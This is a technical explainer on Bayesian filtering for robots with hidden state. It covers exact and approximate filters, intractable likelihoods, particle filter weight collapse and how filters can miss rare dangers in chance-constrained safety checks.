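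$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[f(x)\, p\big] + \frac{1}{2}\, \frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\big[g(x)^2\, p\big].$$

The term with $f$ moves probability along the drift, and the term with $g$ spreads it out. Campillo and Corso obtain the same equation from their general filtering equation by assuming a sensor that provides no information about the state. Solving this equation replaces the prediction integral.

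Whether the solution has a finite description depends on the drift. With $f(x) = -x$ and $g = 1$, a pull towards the centre in proportion to distance, the first two moments follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}E[x] = -E[x], \qquad \frac{d}{dt}E[x^2] = 1 - 2E[x^2],$$

which the robot can solve without knowing anything else about the belief. With $f(x) = -x^3$, a pull that strengthens with the cube of the distance, they become

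$$\frac{d}{dt}E[x] = -E[x^3], \qquad \frac{d}{dt}E[x^3] = 3E[x] - 3E[x^5].$$

The mean now depends on the third moment, which depends on the fifth, and so on without end. A Gaussian belief stops being Gaussian as soon as the robot starts to move, even before the first sensor reading.

### Nonlinear models with exact filters

A few nonlinear models do have exact filters. Beneš found the best-known class in 1981. *New explicit filters and smoothers for diffusions with nonlinear drift and measurements* (1998) states his condition for a one-dimensional state with $g = 1$ and a sensor that is linear in the state: the drift must satisfy

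$$f'(x) + f(x)^2 = \alpha x^2 + \beta x + \gamma$$

for some constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

The drift $f(x) = \tanh x$, which pushes the robot away from the centre at a speed that levels off at 1, meets this condition because $f' + f^2 = 1$. If the robot starts from a known position, its belief is always proportional to $\cosh(x)\, N(x;\, m, v)$, where $m$ and $v$ follow the Kalman formulas for a robot with no drift. This density is a mixture of two Gaussians centred at $m + v$ and $m - v$, so with $m = 0$ and $v = 4$ it has humps near $+4$ and $-4$. Since $m$ and $v$ describe the belief exactly, two humps don't by themselves rule out a finite filter.

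But even halving the drift means that $f' + f^2$ is no longer a quadratic, so the formula stops working.

Brigo (1997), in *A finite dimensional filter with exponential conditional density*, built further examples of exact finite-dimensional filters by working backwards. He fixed the noise, the observation function and a family of densities, then constructed a drift that keeps the filter in a slightly enlarged version of that family. But a robot's drift comes from its motors and the floor, so a designer can't choose it to make the filter finite-dimensional.

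A nonlinear sensor can also prevent the exact filter from having a finite form. Yau and Jia (2005), in *Filtering problem with nonlinear observations and drift terms*, wrote that every known finite-dimensional filter requires observations linear in the state, while practical problems such as tracking often have nonlinear ones. Their claim about known filters seems too strong, since Brigo had allowed a nonlinear observation function eight years earlier, but such exceptions are rare. Campillo and Corso report a theorem by Chaleyat-Maurel and Michel that, roughly, a typical nonlinear model has no finite-dimensional filter.

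### The cubic sensor

For one simple system, Hazewinkel, Marcus and Sussmann (1983), in *Non existence of finite-dimensional filters for conditional statistics of the cubic sensor*, proved that no finite filter exists. The system is

$$dx = dw, \qquad dy = x^3\, dt + dv,$$

where $w$ and $v$ are independent Brownian motions. The state wanders along a line with no drift, and a sensor continuously reports its cube with added noise. Every position has a different cube, so this sensor doesn't confuse left with right as the distance sensor does.

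Hazewinkel and colleagues define a filter broadly, as any finite list of numbers that changes smoothly in response to the readings, together with a smooth function that converts the list into the answer. The answer only has to be the expected value of one chosen function $\phi(x)$, not the whole belief. They showed that if $\phi$ doesn't grow too fast, no such filter exists unless $\phi$ is constant almost everywhere.

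This applies to the probability of being in an unsafe set $U$, such as everything to the right of some point. If $\phi$ is 1 on $U$ and 0 elsewhere, its expected value is $b_t(U)$, the probability that a per-step chance constraint limits. An agent that needs only this probability, and not the full belief, still can't track it exactly with a finite filter.

The proof depends on the order in which things happen to the belief. Leaving out the normalising constant, two operators change the density. One is

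$$L_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\frac{d^2}{dx^2} - \tfrac{1}{2}x^6,$$

which acts all the time, and the other is multiplication by $x^3$, which acts in proportion to the incoming signal. Applying them in one order gives a different result from applying them in the other, and the difference is a new operator, $3x^2\frac{d}{dx} + 3x$. A finite filter has to reproduce the effect of this operator too, along with all the further operators that arise when it is combined with $L_0$ and $x^3$ in the same way.

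This process stops after four operators with a linear sensor, where $x^2$ replaces $x^6$ and $x$ replaces $x^3$, but with the cubic sensor it never stops and generates every differential operator with polynomial coefficients. Hazewinkel and colleagues then use an algebraic theorem to show that smooth changes to a finite list of parameters can reproduce this collection only if every operator in it leaves the parameters unchanged, in which case $\phi$ would have to be constant.

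They add that a sensor reporting $x + \varepsilon x^3$ generates the same infinite collection for any nonzero $\varepsilon$. The obstacle therefore remains as the sensor gets closer to linear, although the Kalman filter's error may well become negligible.

### The cost of a grid

The cubic sensor theorem rules out an exact finite filter but still allows a good approximation. The state in the cubic sensor problem has only one dimension, so a computer can store and update the density at a thousand points along the line, which in effect divides the corridor into cells again.

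A grid becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. A robot's position on a floor has two dimensions, a drone's position and velocity have six, and adding its orientation and rate of rotation makes 12. With 100 points per axis, a grid in $d$ dimensions has $100^d$ points. A prediction takes about the square of that, $100^{2d}$ multiplications, as it did with the corridor's cells. The last column below assumes a computer that performs $10^{18}$ multiplications a second.

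| Dimensions | Grid points | Multiplications per prediction | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^4$ | $10^8$ | under a nanosecond |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{24}$ | about 12 days |
| 12 | $10^{24}$ | $10^{48}$ | about $3 \times 10^{22}$ years |

A drone can reach only nearby points in one step, so a program could skip most of these multiplications. That might make the six-dimensional grid practical, which takes up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per point. The 12-dimensional grid would still be too large to store, at 8 trillion terabytes.

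Even 100 points per axis is fairly coarse. Along a 10-metre corridor, the points are 10 centimetres apart, so only about two cover the last 20 centimetres before the stairs.

Other building blocks can represent a belief with fewer terms than a grid needs. *Closed-form Filtering for Non-linear Systems* uses sums of Gaussians in which some coefficients may be negative. Products and integrals of these sums have closed forms, so the filter can compute both of its integrals exactly if the transition model and the observation likelihood are also sums of this kind. For most robots they aren't, so the designer has to approximate them first, and the filter is then exact only for the approximate model.

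### Systems that switch between modes

Sometimes the exact belief has a finite description, but the description keeps growing. Suppose the robot's wheels either grip or slip on each step, and in each mode the motion is linear with Gaussian noise. If the robot knew the sequence of modes, it could use the Kalman filter. Since it doesn't, its exact belief is a weighted sum with one Gaussian for every possible sequence. With $k$ modes, there are $k^t$ Gaussians after $t$ steps, as *Sequential Inference for Latent Force Models* (2012) notes. A robot with two modes that updates ten times a second would have about a million Gaussians after two seconds and about $10^{15}$ after five.

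The Gaussians for an early slip and a late slip have different means, even though both slips leave the robot in the same place. This is because the readings taken between the two slip times have already partly corrected the estimate for the early slip.

Programs therefore merge Gaussians as they run. *Inferring Multi-Timescale Neural Dynamics with Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) replaces the mixture entering each mode with one Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. When the observations are linear with Gaussian noise, the next update is exact for that Gaussian, but generally not for the original mixture.

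The growth is slower in some other models. *Optimal filtering and the dual process* (Papaspiliopoulos and Ruggiero, 2014) describes a class in which the computation needed for filtering grows only polynomially with the number of readings, and calls such filters computable. In these models, each component of the mixture has a whole-number index. A reading can raise the index, while the prediction step turns a component into a finite set of components whose indices are no higher. The class includes the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross process, often used to model interest rates, and the Wright–Fisher process from population genetics. Like the Beneš filter, these filters rely on a special match between the motion and the sensor.

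### When even an approximation is hard

Lerner and Parr (2001), in *Inference in Hybrid Networks*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can reliably reduce a mixture like this one, with $10^{15}$ Gaussians, to the few that matter in every case. P = NP would mean that computers could quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Hybrid networks combine discrete variables, such as modes, with continuous variables that are linear and Gaussian once the discrete ones are fixed. Switching systems are a special case.

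The proof disguises a well-known hard puzzle, Subset Sum, as a question about a sensor. The puzzle gives a list of whole numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a target $L$, and asks whether some of the numbers add up to exactly $L$. In robot terms, the construction works like this:

1. At step $i$, a hidden coin toss decides whether the robot stays put or jumps forward $s_i$ metres, with a very small random error either way.
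2. After $n$ steps, the belief has a narrow peak at every sum that the numbers can produce, with up to $2^n$ peaks in all.
3. A sensor reads $L$. With probability ½ it works and reports the robot's position almost exactly. Otherwise it is broken and produces a random number centred on $L - \sqrt{2n}$.
4. The agent has to work out the probability that the sensor is working.

If some of the numbers add up to $L$, there is a peak at $L$ and the probability is above ½. If none do, a working sensor would almost never read $L$, and the probability is below ½. By making the errors smaller, Lerner and Parr bring these probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as they like. Any algorithm guaranteed to estimate the probability with an error below 0.5 would therefore solve the puzzle. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller maximum error than always answering "0.5". If all the variables were discrete,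 inference in a network of the same shape would take only linear time.

This is a worst-case result, and its proof uses an unusual robot. Subset Sum is hard only when its numbers have many digits, so the robot must jump enormous distances. But Lerner and Parr show that the problem stays hard with moderate jumps. The same proof works with a puzzle about products instead of sums, where the jumps are logarithms of the numbers. Even so, they expect many real systems to be easier. In fault diagnosis, for example, most combinations of faults are very unlikely, and a small set of Gaussians often approximates the full mixture well. Their algorithm considers combinations in order of prior probability. They also found that random sampling has difficulty here because it rarely draws a fault. This matters for safety because a rare fault may account for most of the danger.

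### Filtering and planning are hard for different reasons

Lerner and Parr's robot never chooses an action, so none of the difficulty comes from planning. The best-known hardness result for POMDPs, however, is about planning. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that finding an optimal policy with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and at least as hard as Subset Sum. They also showed that an agent most likely can't follow an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance. With no observations, the problem is NP-complete. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* cites a 1999 proof by Madani and colleagues that, without a time limit, the undecidability of thresholds for reaching a goal extends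 to the other main criteria for a good policy.

These planning results apply even to POMDPs with finitely many states, where the filter is exact and takes comparatively little compute. An agent could therefore have an exact belief and still be unable to find the best policy. Conversely, a robot that follows a fixed route has nothing to plan, but if its sensor is cubic, it still has no finite formula for the probability that it is in the unsafe set.

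## The three likelihoods that can be intractable

The exact filters described so far use a formula for the observation likelihood. Such a formula exists for the door sensor and for the sensor that reports the cube of a position, but not for a camera, because nobody can write down the probability density of a particular photograph given that the robot stands 30 centimetres from the stairs. Researchers call this an intractable likelihood, and they use the same phrase for two other quantities.

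The observation likelihood, $Z(o \mid x', a)$, concerns one reading and one state. The evidence averages it over the predicted belief:

$$P(o \mid b, a) = \int Z(o \mid x', a) \int T(x' \mid x, a)\, b(x)\, dx\, dx'.$$

The likelihood of a whole record matters when the model has unknown parameters $\theta$, such as how often the wheels slip. It is the probability density of all the readings in a run, and it integrates over every path the robot could have taken:

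$$p_\theta(o_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \int b_0(x_0) \prod_{t=1}^{n} T_\theta(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, a_t)\, Z_\theta(o_t \mid x_t, a_t)\; dx_{0:n}.$$

It also equals the product of the evidence at every step, as Tsampourakis and Elvira (2026) note in *Truncated Neural Likelihood Estimation for Simulation-Based Inference in State-Space Models*.

### One obstacle at a time

If the cleaning robot in the three-cell corridor swaps its door sensor for a camera, the evidence is still a sum of three products, but the robot can't compute them because it lacks one factor, the observation likelihood. *Parameter Estimation in Hidden Markov Models with Intractable Likelihoods* (Yıldırım, Singh and colleagues, 2013) calls an observation density intractable if a program can draw samples from it but can't evaluate it, or can do so only with a prohibitive amount of computation. For example, a rendering program can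 produce a picture from any position, but it can't compute the density of a given picture.

The evidence can be the only obstacle even when the robot stands still. Suppose its belief is $N(0, 4)$, and a sensor that reports $x^3$ with noise of variance 1 reads 3. The new belief is proportional to

$$e^{-x^2/8}\; e^{-(3-x^3)^2/2},$$

which the robot can calculate at any point. It lacks only the area under the curve, for which there is no elementary formula. In one dimension a computer can add up a thousand thin strips instead. For a drone with a 12-dimensional state, the same approach needs the grid that was too large to store.

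The likelihood of a record can be intractable even with a good filter. Suppose a filter estimates the evidence to within about 5% at each step, which is accurate enough for steering. Over 1,000 steps, the product of these estimates is typically wrong by a factor of about five if the errors are independent. An error that large could easily give the wrong slip rate a higher estimated likelihood than the right one. A robot that already knows its slip rate doesn't need to compute this product.

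Methods differ in which of the three they need:

| Method | Observation likelihood | Evidence | Likelihood of a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes filter | evaluates it | computes it | not needed |
| Ordinary particle filter | evaluates it at each particle | estimates it | not needed |
| Particle filter with simulated readings | only draws samples from it | estimates it for a blurred sensor | not needed |
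| Parameter search with a particle filter | evaluates it at each particle | estimates it | estimates it |
| Parameter search with a learned likelihood | only draws samples from it | some versions learn it | learns it |

### Estimating the likelihood of a record

An ordinary particle filter moves each sample state at random according to the transition model, then weights it by the observation likelihood. Yıldırım and colleagues point out that the filter doesn't need the normalising constant, because dividing the weights by their sum is enough.

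The average weight before that division estimates the evidence. Suppose that after the earlier drive to the right, 12 of 20 particles are in cell 2 and 8 are in cell 3, where the likelihoods of the sensor reading "door" are 0.2 and 0.8. When the sensor reads "door", the average weight is $(12 \times 0.2 + 8 \times 0.8)/20 = 0.44$, while the true evidence is 0.50. The normalized weights of the particles in cell 3 add up to 0.73, close to the correct probability of 0.72.

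Multiplying these averages over time gives an estimate of the record's likelihood. *Augmentation Schemes for Particle MCMC* (2014) cites a proof that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs of the filter is the true likelihood.

A method called particle marginal Metropolis–Hastings uses this estimate to learn the parameters:

1. Propose a new parameter value $\theta'$, such as a slightly higher slip rate.
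2. Run a particle filter over the whole record with $\theta'$ to get an estimate $\hat L(\theta')$.
3. Move from the current value $\theta$ to $\theta'$ with probability $\min\{1,\ \hat L(\theta')\,p(\theta') / \hat L(\theta)\,p(\theta)\}$, where $p$ is the prior. (This is the rule for proposals that are equally likely in both directions.)
4. Repeat many times and keep the values visited.

*Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains that this works because the likelihood estimates are unbiased. In the long run, the parameter values follow their exact posterior distribution, even though every likelihood estimate is noisy. The number of particles mainly affects the speed. With too few, one chance overestimate can hold the search at a poor value for a long time. *Forecasting observables with particle filters* (2019) notes that adding particles brings the search's efficiency as close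 as desired to that of a search with the exact likelihood.

### Filtering with simulated readings

None of this helps a robot that can't evaluate $Z$ at all, but if the robot can simulate its sensor, it can compare simulated readings with the real one, an approach called approximate Bayesian computation. Yıldırım and colleagues describe a filter of this kind that Jasra and others published in 2012. In its simplest form, the filter moves each particle according to the transition model and simulates a reading from the particle's new state. It keeps only the particles whose simulated reading is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the real one, then resamples them back to the original number.

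With enough particles, the result is the correct belief for a sensor that adds extra random noise of up to $\varepsilon$ to each reading. A smaller tolerance therefore gives a more accurate belief, but fewer particles survive. If a reading is a single number with Gaussian noise and the tolerance is 0.1 standard deviations, a particle in the state that best explains the reading survives about 8% of the time. If the reading consists of ten such numbers and all must match this closely, the particle survives about once in 100 billion attempts. Raising the tolerance to one standard deviation increases that to about 2%. The survival rate keeps falling as readings include more numbers, and a camera image has millions. Jasra (2014), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation for a Class of Time Series Models*, recommends the approach mainly for readings of low to moderate dimension.

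The extra blur can hide danger. Suppose the robot's belief is $N(0,4)$, its sensor noise has variance 1, and everything beyond 5 metres is unsafe. Yıldırım and colleagues blur with Gaussian noise, and a blur with standard deviation 1 raises the sensor's effective noise variance to 2.

| Reading | Exact probability of being beyond 5 m | With the blur |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 41% | 19% |

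The blur makes the robot rely more on its previous belief. This does little harm when the reading is reassuring, but it also makes the robot discount warnings.

Jasra bounds this error. Under strong assumptions, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of the unsafe set by at most $C\varepsilon$, where $C$ doesn't depend on how long the filter has run. *Approximate Bayesian Computational methods* (2011) links this stability to good mixing, which roughly means that the system's state soon stops depending on where it started. But the bound is on the absolute error, so it is little use for enforcing a chance constraint of 0.1% unless the designer knows $C$ and can run the filter with a tolerance small enough to make $C\varepsilon$ much smaller than 0.001.

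### Learned likelihoods

A designer with labelled data can instead train a model to estimate the missing density. *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (2026) describes a robot that learns its observation likelihood in advance from pairs of sensor readings and correct labels. The paper suggests mixtures of Gaussians for spectral data and neural networks for images. The robot's particle filter then multiplies each particle's weight by the learned likelihood, as it would with a known one.

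Image classifiers are easier to come by than models of image density, and they can do the same job. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, start from Bayes' rule for a finite set of states:

$$Z(o \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid o)\, P(o)}{P(s)}.$$

The factor $P(o)$ is the same for every state, so it cancels when the filter normalises the belief. If $P(s)$ is uniform, it cancels too, and the classifier's output $P(s \mid o)$ can replace the likelihood. The resulting belief is provably exact if the classifier is exact.

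The assumption that $P(s)$ is uniform is easy to overlook. Suppose 90% of the training images show open floor and 10% show stairs, and the robot receives a blurred image that is equally probable in both places. A well-calibrated classifier outputs a 90% probability of floor. If the robot uses this output as a likelihood, it multiplies the odds of floor by nine, although the image contains no information about which place it shows. After three such images, a belief of 50% in stairs falls to 0.14%. Dividing the output by the training frequencies corrects this.

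In one test by Schäfers and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid of flower photographs and must avoid the poisonous species. It scored 56.6 with the classifier, 57.8 when told what each image showed, and 24.3 when it ignored the images. Noise caused more trouble in a task where a car must read a traffic light. The classifier often assigned high confidence to wrong predictions on noisy images, and their methods for discarding uncertain predictions couldn't catch those errors.

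Neural networks can also learn the likelihood of a whole record. Sequential neural likelihood simulates many runs with different parameters and trains a network to predict the density of a run from its parameters. Tsampourakis and Elvira found that this method needs many simulations and works poorly on long records. Each simulated run gives only one training example. Their version learns the density of the next reading given the parameters and the last $L$ readings, so a run of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 examples. This assumes that older readings soon stop mattering, which fails for a robot whose map may be permanently wrong, because the truncated likelihood would drop an early reading that could reveal the error. Learned world models often use a variational bound instead, which is a computable lower limit on the logarithm of the record's likelihood.

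### Is the likelihood the main difficulty?

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Tensor Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space*, attribute the difficulty of estimating beliefs in continuous state spaces largely to the intractable likelihood. The argument seems to need three premises:

1. Estimating the belief requires the likelihood.
2. In continuous state spaces, the likelihood is usually intractable.
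3. With a tractable likelihood, estimating the belief would be much easier.

If "likelihood" means the observation likelihood, the first premise holds for the exact filter and the ordinary particle filter, but not for the filter with simulated readings, which needs only a simulator. If "likelihood" means the likelihood of a record, the premise fails for any agent that already knows its model.

The second premise confuses whether $Z$ has a formula with whether the state space is continuous. The first depends on the sensor. A camera has no formula for $Z$ even in a corridor of three cells, while a position sensor with Gaussian noise has one even in a continuous corridor. The evidence, however, does become harder to compute in a continuous space, because the sum over cells becomes an integral.

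The jumping robot in Lerner and Parr's hardness proof is a good test of the third premise. Every density in the robot's model can be evaluated, and the model has no parameters to learn. Yet the proof shows that it is hard to guarantee even a rough estimate of the probability that the robot's sensor works.

A defender of the claim could correctly answer that the evidence is the intractable likelihood for the jumping robot. The density of a reading from a broken sensor is known, so the robot could work out the probability that its sensor is working from the evidence. But the evidence usually isn't enough. Given its evidence, the robot with the cubic sensor could compute the exact density of its belief at every point, but it would still need another integral to find the probability that it is past the top step. Once it moved, it would need a further integral for every point of the next prediction.

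So the claim is most convincing for robots with cameras, where filtering can't start without some substitute for $Z$. But it doesn't explain why continuous states are hard, because the integrals over states would remain even with an exact formula for $Z$. *Bayesian filtering with intractable likelihood using sequential MCMC* (Septier, Peters and Nevat) treats the two difficulties separately, using approximate Bayesian computation for the missing observation density and a different sampling method for the high dimension.

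### Models that the data cannot tell apart

When the model is unknown, even an exact likelihood for every record may not be enough to identify which states are dangerous. Suppose the cleaning robot's motor can overheat, and none of its sensors responds to the motor's temperature. In model A, driving fast overheats the motor, while in model B driving slowly does, because the fan stops at low speed. The models are otherwise identical, so they give every record the same likelihood, whatever the robot does. Ten minutes of fast driving puts the robot in the unsafe set under model A but not under model B, and ten minutes of slow driving does the reverse. Because the likelihoods are equal, applying Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the models the same as in the prior.

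The same can happen when the hidden state does affect later readings. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, give an example with three states: left, middle and right. A "reset" action moves the system to the left state, a "sense" action shows whether it is there, and a "float" action moves it at random without revealing anything. They give one set of probabilities for "float" and a transformation that produces another:

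| Float from | First model: to left / middle / right | Second model: to left / middle / right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.400 / 0.500 / 0.100 | 0.400 / 0.074 / 0.526 |
| Middle | 0.500 / 0.100 / 0.400 | 0 / 0.474 / 0.526 |
| Right | 0 / 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.475 / 0.399 / 0.126 |

The two models predict the same readings for every sequence of actions. After a reset and two floats, for example, the probability of the left state is 0.41 in both. But if the right state is unsafe, a reset followed by one float carries a risk of 10% in the first model and 53% in the second. Part of this gap comes from how the states are named, since swapping "middle" and "right" in the second model lowers its figure to 7%. But no choice of names makes the models agree. Even after the swap, a risk limit of 9% would forbid that history in the first model and allow it in the second.

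Shaw and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions on the model, their algorithm recovers the probability of each group of states that share the same distributions of readings. Here the left state is one group, and the middle and right states form another. A designer can therefore learn the risk from observations alone if the unsafe set is made up of whole groups, but not in general if it includes only part of a group. Good predictions are not evidence that a model's hidden part is correct. In their experiments, expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting such models, consistently learned to predict the readings correctly with the wrong transition and observation probabilities.

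Records of someone else's behaviour can mislead even about outcomes that are visible. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) considers data from a driver who could see something the agent can't. Suppose a child is about to step out from behind a bus in 10% of cases, and a car that doesn't brake then always hits the child. The human driver sees the child and brakes in 95% of those cases, and never brakes when there is no child. Among the recorded cases where the driver didn't brake, the collision rate is $0.005/0.905$, or about 0.6%. An agent that can't see the child would face a 10% risk if it didn't brake. More data of the same kind would make the 0.6% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. Jing and Nakahira correct for the difference with methods from causal reinforcement learning, which need further information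 or assumptions about the hidden variable.

Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, rely on prior knowledge instead. They assume the designer knows the general form of the dynamics and has a prior from which the true parameters were drawn. Their method samples parameters and starting states that fit the record. Because the motion in their model has no noise, each sample determines a whole path, which avoids the integral over paths. They use some of the samples to look for a region that the system can't leave, then test that region on the others. If the region passes, it is also safe for the real system with high probability, provided the prior is right. For the robot with the overheating motor, if the prior contained only model A, slow driving would be safe in every sample, and no sensor reading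 would contradict the samples.

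## Gaussian and particle approximations and the dangers they miss

Even with a known transition model and observation likelihood, a robot has to store its belief in finite memory. Engineers usually approximate the belief with a single Gaussian or with a few hundred to a few thousand sample states. A Gaussian can have the wrong shape and so assign too much or too little probability to the unsafe set. Samples can follow any shape, but they easily miss improbable dangers.

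### One Gaussian for two humps

The extended Kalman filter replaces each curved function in the model with its tangent at the current mean and then applies the Kalman formulas. The unscented Kalman filter keeps the curved functions, passes a few states called sigma points through them, and fits a Gaussian to the results. Both filters need little computation. The unscented filter uses three sigma points for a robot with a one-dimensional state and 25 for a drone with a 12-dimensional state. Both filters work well when the functions are nearly straight over the region that holds most of the belief.

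Both of them fail with the sensor that reports only distance from the centre. The robot's belief was $N(0, 4)$, the sensor read 3, and the exact new belief had equal humps at $+2.4$ and $-2.4$. Suppose there is a drop beyond $x = 3$ and the robot drives exactly one metre to the right. It falls if it started beyond $x = 2$. The right-hand hump holds half the belief, and about two thirds of that hump lies beyond 2, so the risk is about 34%.

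| Method | Belief after the reading | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | two humps | 34% |
| Gaussian with the exact mean and variance | $N(0,\ 6.6)$ | 22% |
| Unscented filter | $N(0,\ 4)$ | 16% |
| Extended filter, old mean at $+0.1$ | $N(2.42,\ 0.8)$ | 68% |
| Extended filter, old mean at $-0.1$ | $N(-2.42,\ 0.8)$ | under 0.0001% |

The unscented filter's two outer sigma points lie at equal distances from the centre, so they give the same predicted reading. The filter therefore computes zero correlation between position and reading, sets the Kalman gain to zero and leaves the belief unchanged. The extended filter can't start from a mean of exactly 0, because $|x|$ has no tangent there. If the old mean is 10 centimetres to the right or left of 0, the filter uses the tangent on that side and puts the whole belief in the hump on that side. The exact risk is 36% when the old mean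 is on the right and 31% when it is on the left.

Even the Gaussian with the exact mean and variance understates the risk by a third, because it peaks between the humps. If the drop were beyond $x = 5$, the Gaussian would instead overstate the risk, giving 6% when the exact value is 1.8%.

A cautious designer can bound the risk using the mean and variance, without assuming a Gaussian shape. By Cantelli's inequality, a distribution with mean 0 and variance 6.6 has at most 62% of its mass above 2. That bound is safe here but very loose, and for the drop beyond $x = 5$ it gives 29%. It also requires the exact mean and variance, which neither filter computes.

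### Moving, weighting and resampling

A particle filter does not assume that the belief has a particular shape. It moves sample states, called particles, at random and weights them by the observation likelihood. The simplest version, the bootstrap filter, dates from 1993. It also resamples, drawing a new set of particles from the old one with probabilities equal to the weights (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and Särkkä, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs*, 2025).

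Suppose the corridor has no drop and six particles represent the two humps. The robot drives a metre to the right with some wheel slip, and the distance sensor then reads 3.4.

| Old position | After the drive | Likelihood of 3.4 (relative) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | −2.1 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| −2.4 | −1.2 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| −1.7 | −0.9 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
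| 3.3 | 4.4 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The particles on the left now hold 21% of the weight. The exact belief puts 27% there, so six particles approximate it fairly well in this case.

Resampling then copies particles with high weight and drops those with low weight. Without it, the filter would spend more and more of its computation on particles with almost no weight. But resampling is random, and six independent draws miss all three left-hand particles with probability $0.79^6$, or about 25%. The filter then puts all its probability on the right-hand hump, even though the sensor data don't justify this.

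A common compromise is to resample only when the weights become very uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds all the weight. For the six particles above, it is 4.0.

### When one particle takes all the weight

When the state has many dimensions, the particle weights can become extremely uneven after a single sensor reading. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) studied a state with $d$ independent components, each with a standard Gaussian belief, and a sensor that reports every component with noise of variance 1. The logarithm of a particle's likelihood is then a sum of $d$ terms, one per component, so its standard deviation across particles grows like $\sqrt{d}$ and is typically about $\sqrt{2.5\,d}$ for this model.

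The weight is the exponential of that sum, so a particle whose log-likelihood is one standard deviation above another's gets about five times the weight in one dimension, about 240 times in 12 dimensions, and about 7 million times in 100. In high dimensions, the best particle therefore gets nearly all the weight, even though it may be far from the true state.

Adding particles helps little. In simulations, Bengtsson and colleagues increased the number of particles from 316 in 10 dimensions to 100,000 in 100 dimensions, and the largest weight still moved towards 1. They proved that for the Gaussian model this collapse occurs unless the number of particles grows at least exponentially with the dimension. Sensor noise with heavier tails only slowed the collapse. They also note that resampling improves filters in low dimensions but does not remove the cause of the collapse. *Sharp failure rates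 for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion in terms of an "effective dimension", which can be smaller than the number of state variables.

Collapse is particularly bad for a safety check. When one particle has nearly all the weight, the estimated probability of the unsafe set is close to 0 or 1, depending on whether that particle is in the set. Someone who saw only the filter's output would think the agent was sure of its position.

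In a similar Gaussian example, *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) found that a 200-dimensional state needs at least $10^{11}$ particles. In its theory, the required number depends on the variance of the observation's log-likelihood rather than on the dimension itself. A very accurate sensor can therefore make many particles necessary even in one dimension. Suppose 1,000 particles are spread evenly along a 10-metre corridor and a sensor reports the position to within about a centimetre. Only a few particles are near the reported position, so the effective sample size falls to about 3.5, lower than it would be with a less accurate sensor.

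Most robots have far fewer dimensions than the systems that motivated this work. *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* (2013) reports that the curse does not affect most classical tracking tasks but is prohibitive for weather models, which can have ten million dimensions. It proposes local filters that exploit the weak correlation between distant parts of such a system. Local filters would probably do little for a single drone, whose position, speed and tilt are closely linked. A filter can also use the newest reading to choose where to propagate its particles, as Abdulsamad and colleagues suggest for higher dimensions. This delays the collapse, but in linear Gaussian systems even the best one-step version still needs a number of particles that grows exponentially with the variance of the log-weights.

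### Dangers too rare to sample

A particle filter with well-balanced weights can still have no particles in the unsafe set. If that set has probability 0.001, then 1,000 independent particles all miss it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 particles. Estimating the set's probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000. If uneven weights or repeated copies make 1,000 particles equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the chance of missing the set is about 90%.

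The error also affects chance constraints. Suppose a constraint limits the probability of the unsafe set to 0.1%, but the true probability is 0.3%. A filter with 1,000 independent particles accepts the situation if at most one of them is in the unsafe set, which happens about 20% of the time. A safety filter that tests each particle separately, for example with a barrier function, can also accept an unsafe situation when no particle is in danger.

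Later warnings may not correct the error. Suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance of being beside the stairs and then receives a reading that is 500 times more likely there than anywhere else. The exact filter raises the probability to 33%. A particle filter with no particle beside the stairs leaves it at zero, because reweighting only changes the weights of existing particles. The filter can recover only if motion noise later moves a particle to the right place.

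Tan and Xu describe an extreme case in which an agent searches for an item in one of $K$ places and its sensor makes no errors. A set of $J$ particles misses the true place with probability $(1 - 1/K)^J$. If it does, then when the agent looks there and sees the item, that observation has zero likelihood for every particle.

A designer can put extra particles in a dangerous region and reduce their weights to compensate. For example, 500 particles could share a total weight of 0.001. This is importance sampling, the same principle that justifies the weighting step, and it works very well for a danger the designer knows about, such as a staircase. It doesn't help with a danger the designer hasn't thought of, or with one whose location depends on a long sequence of unlikely events.

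### From filter error to decision error

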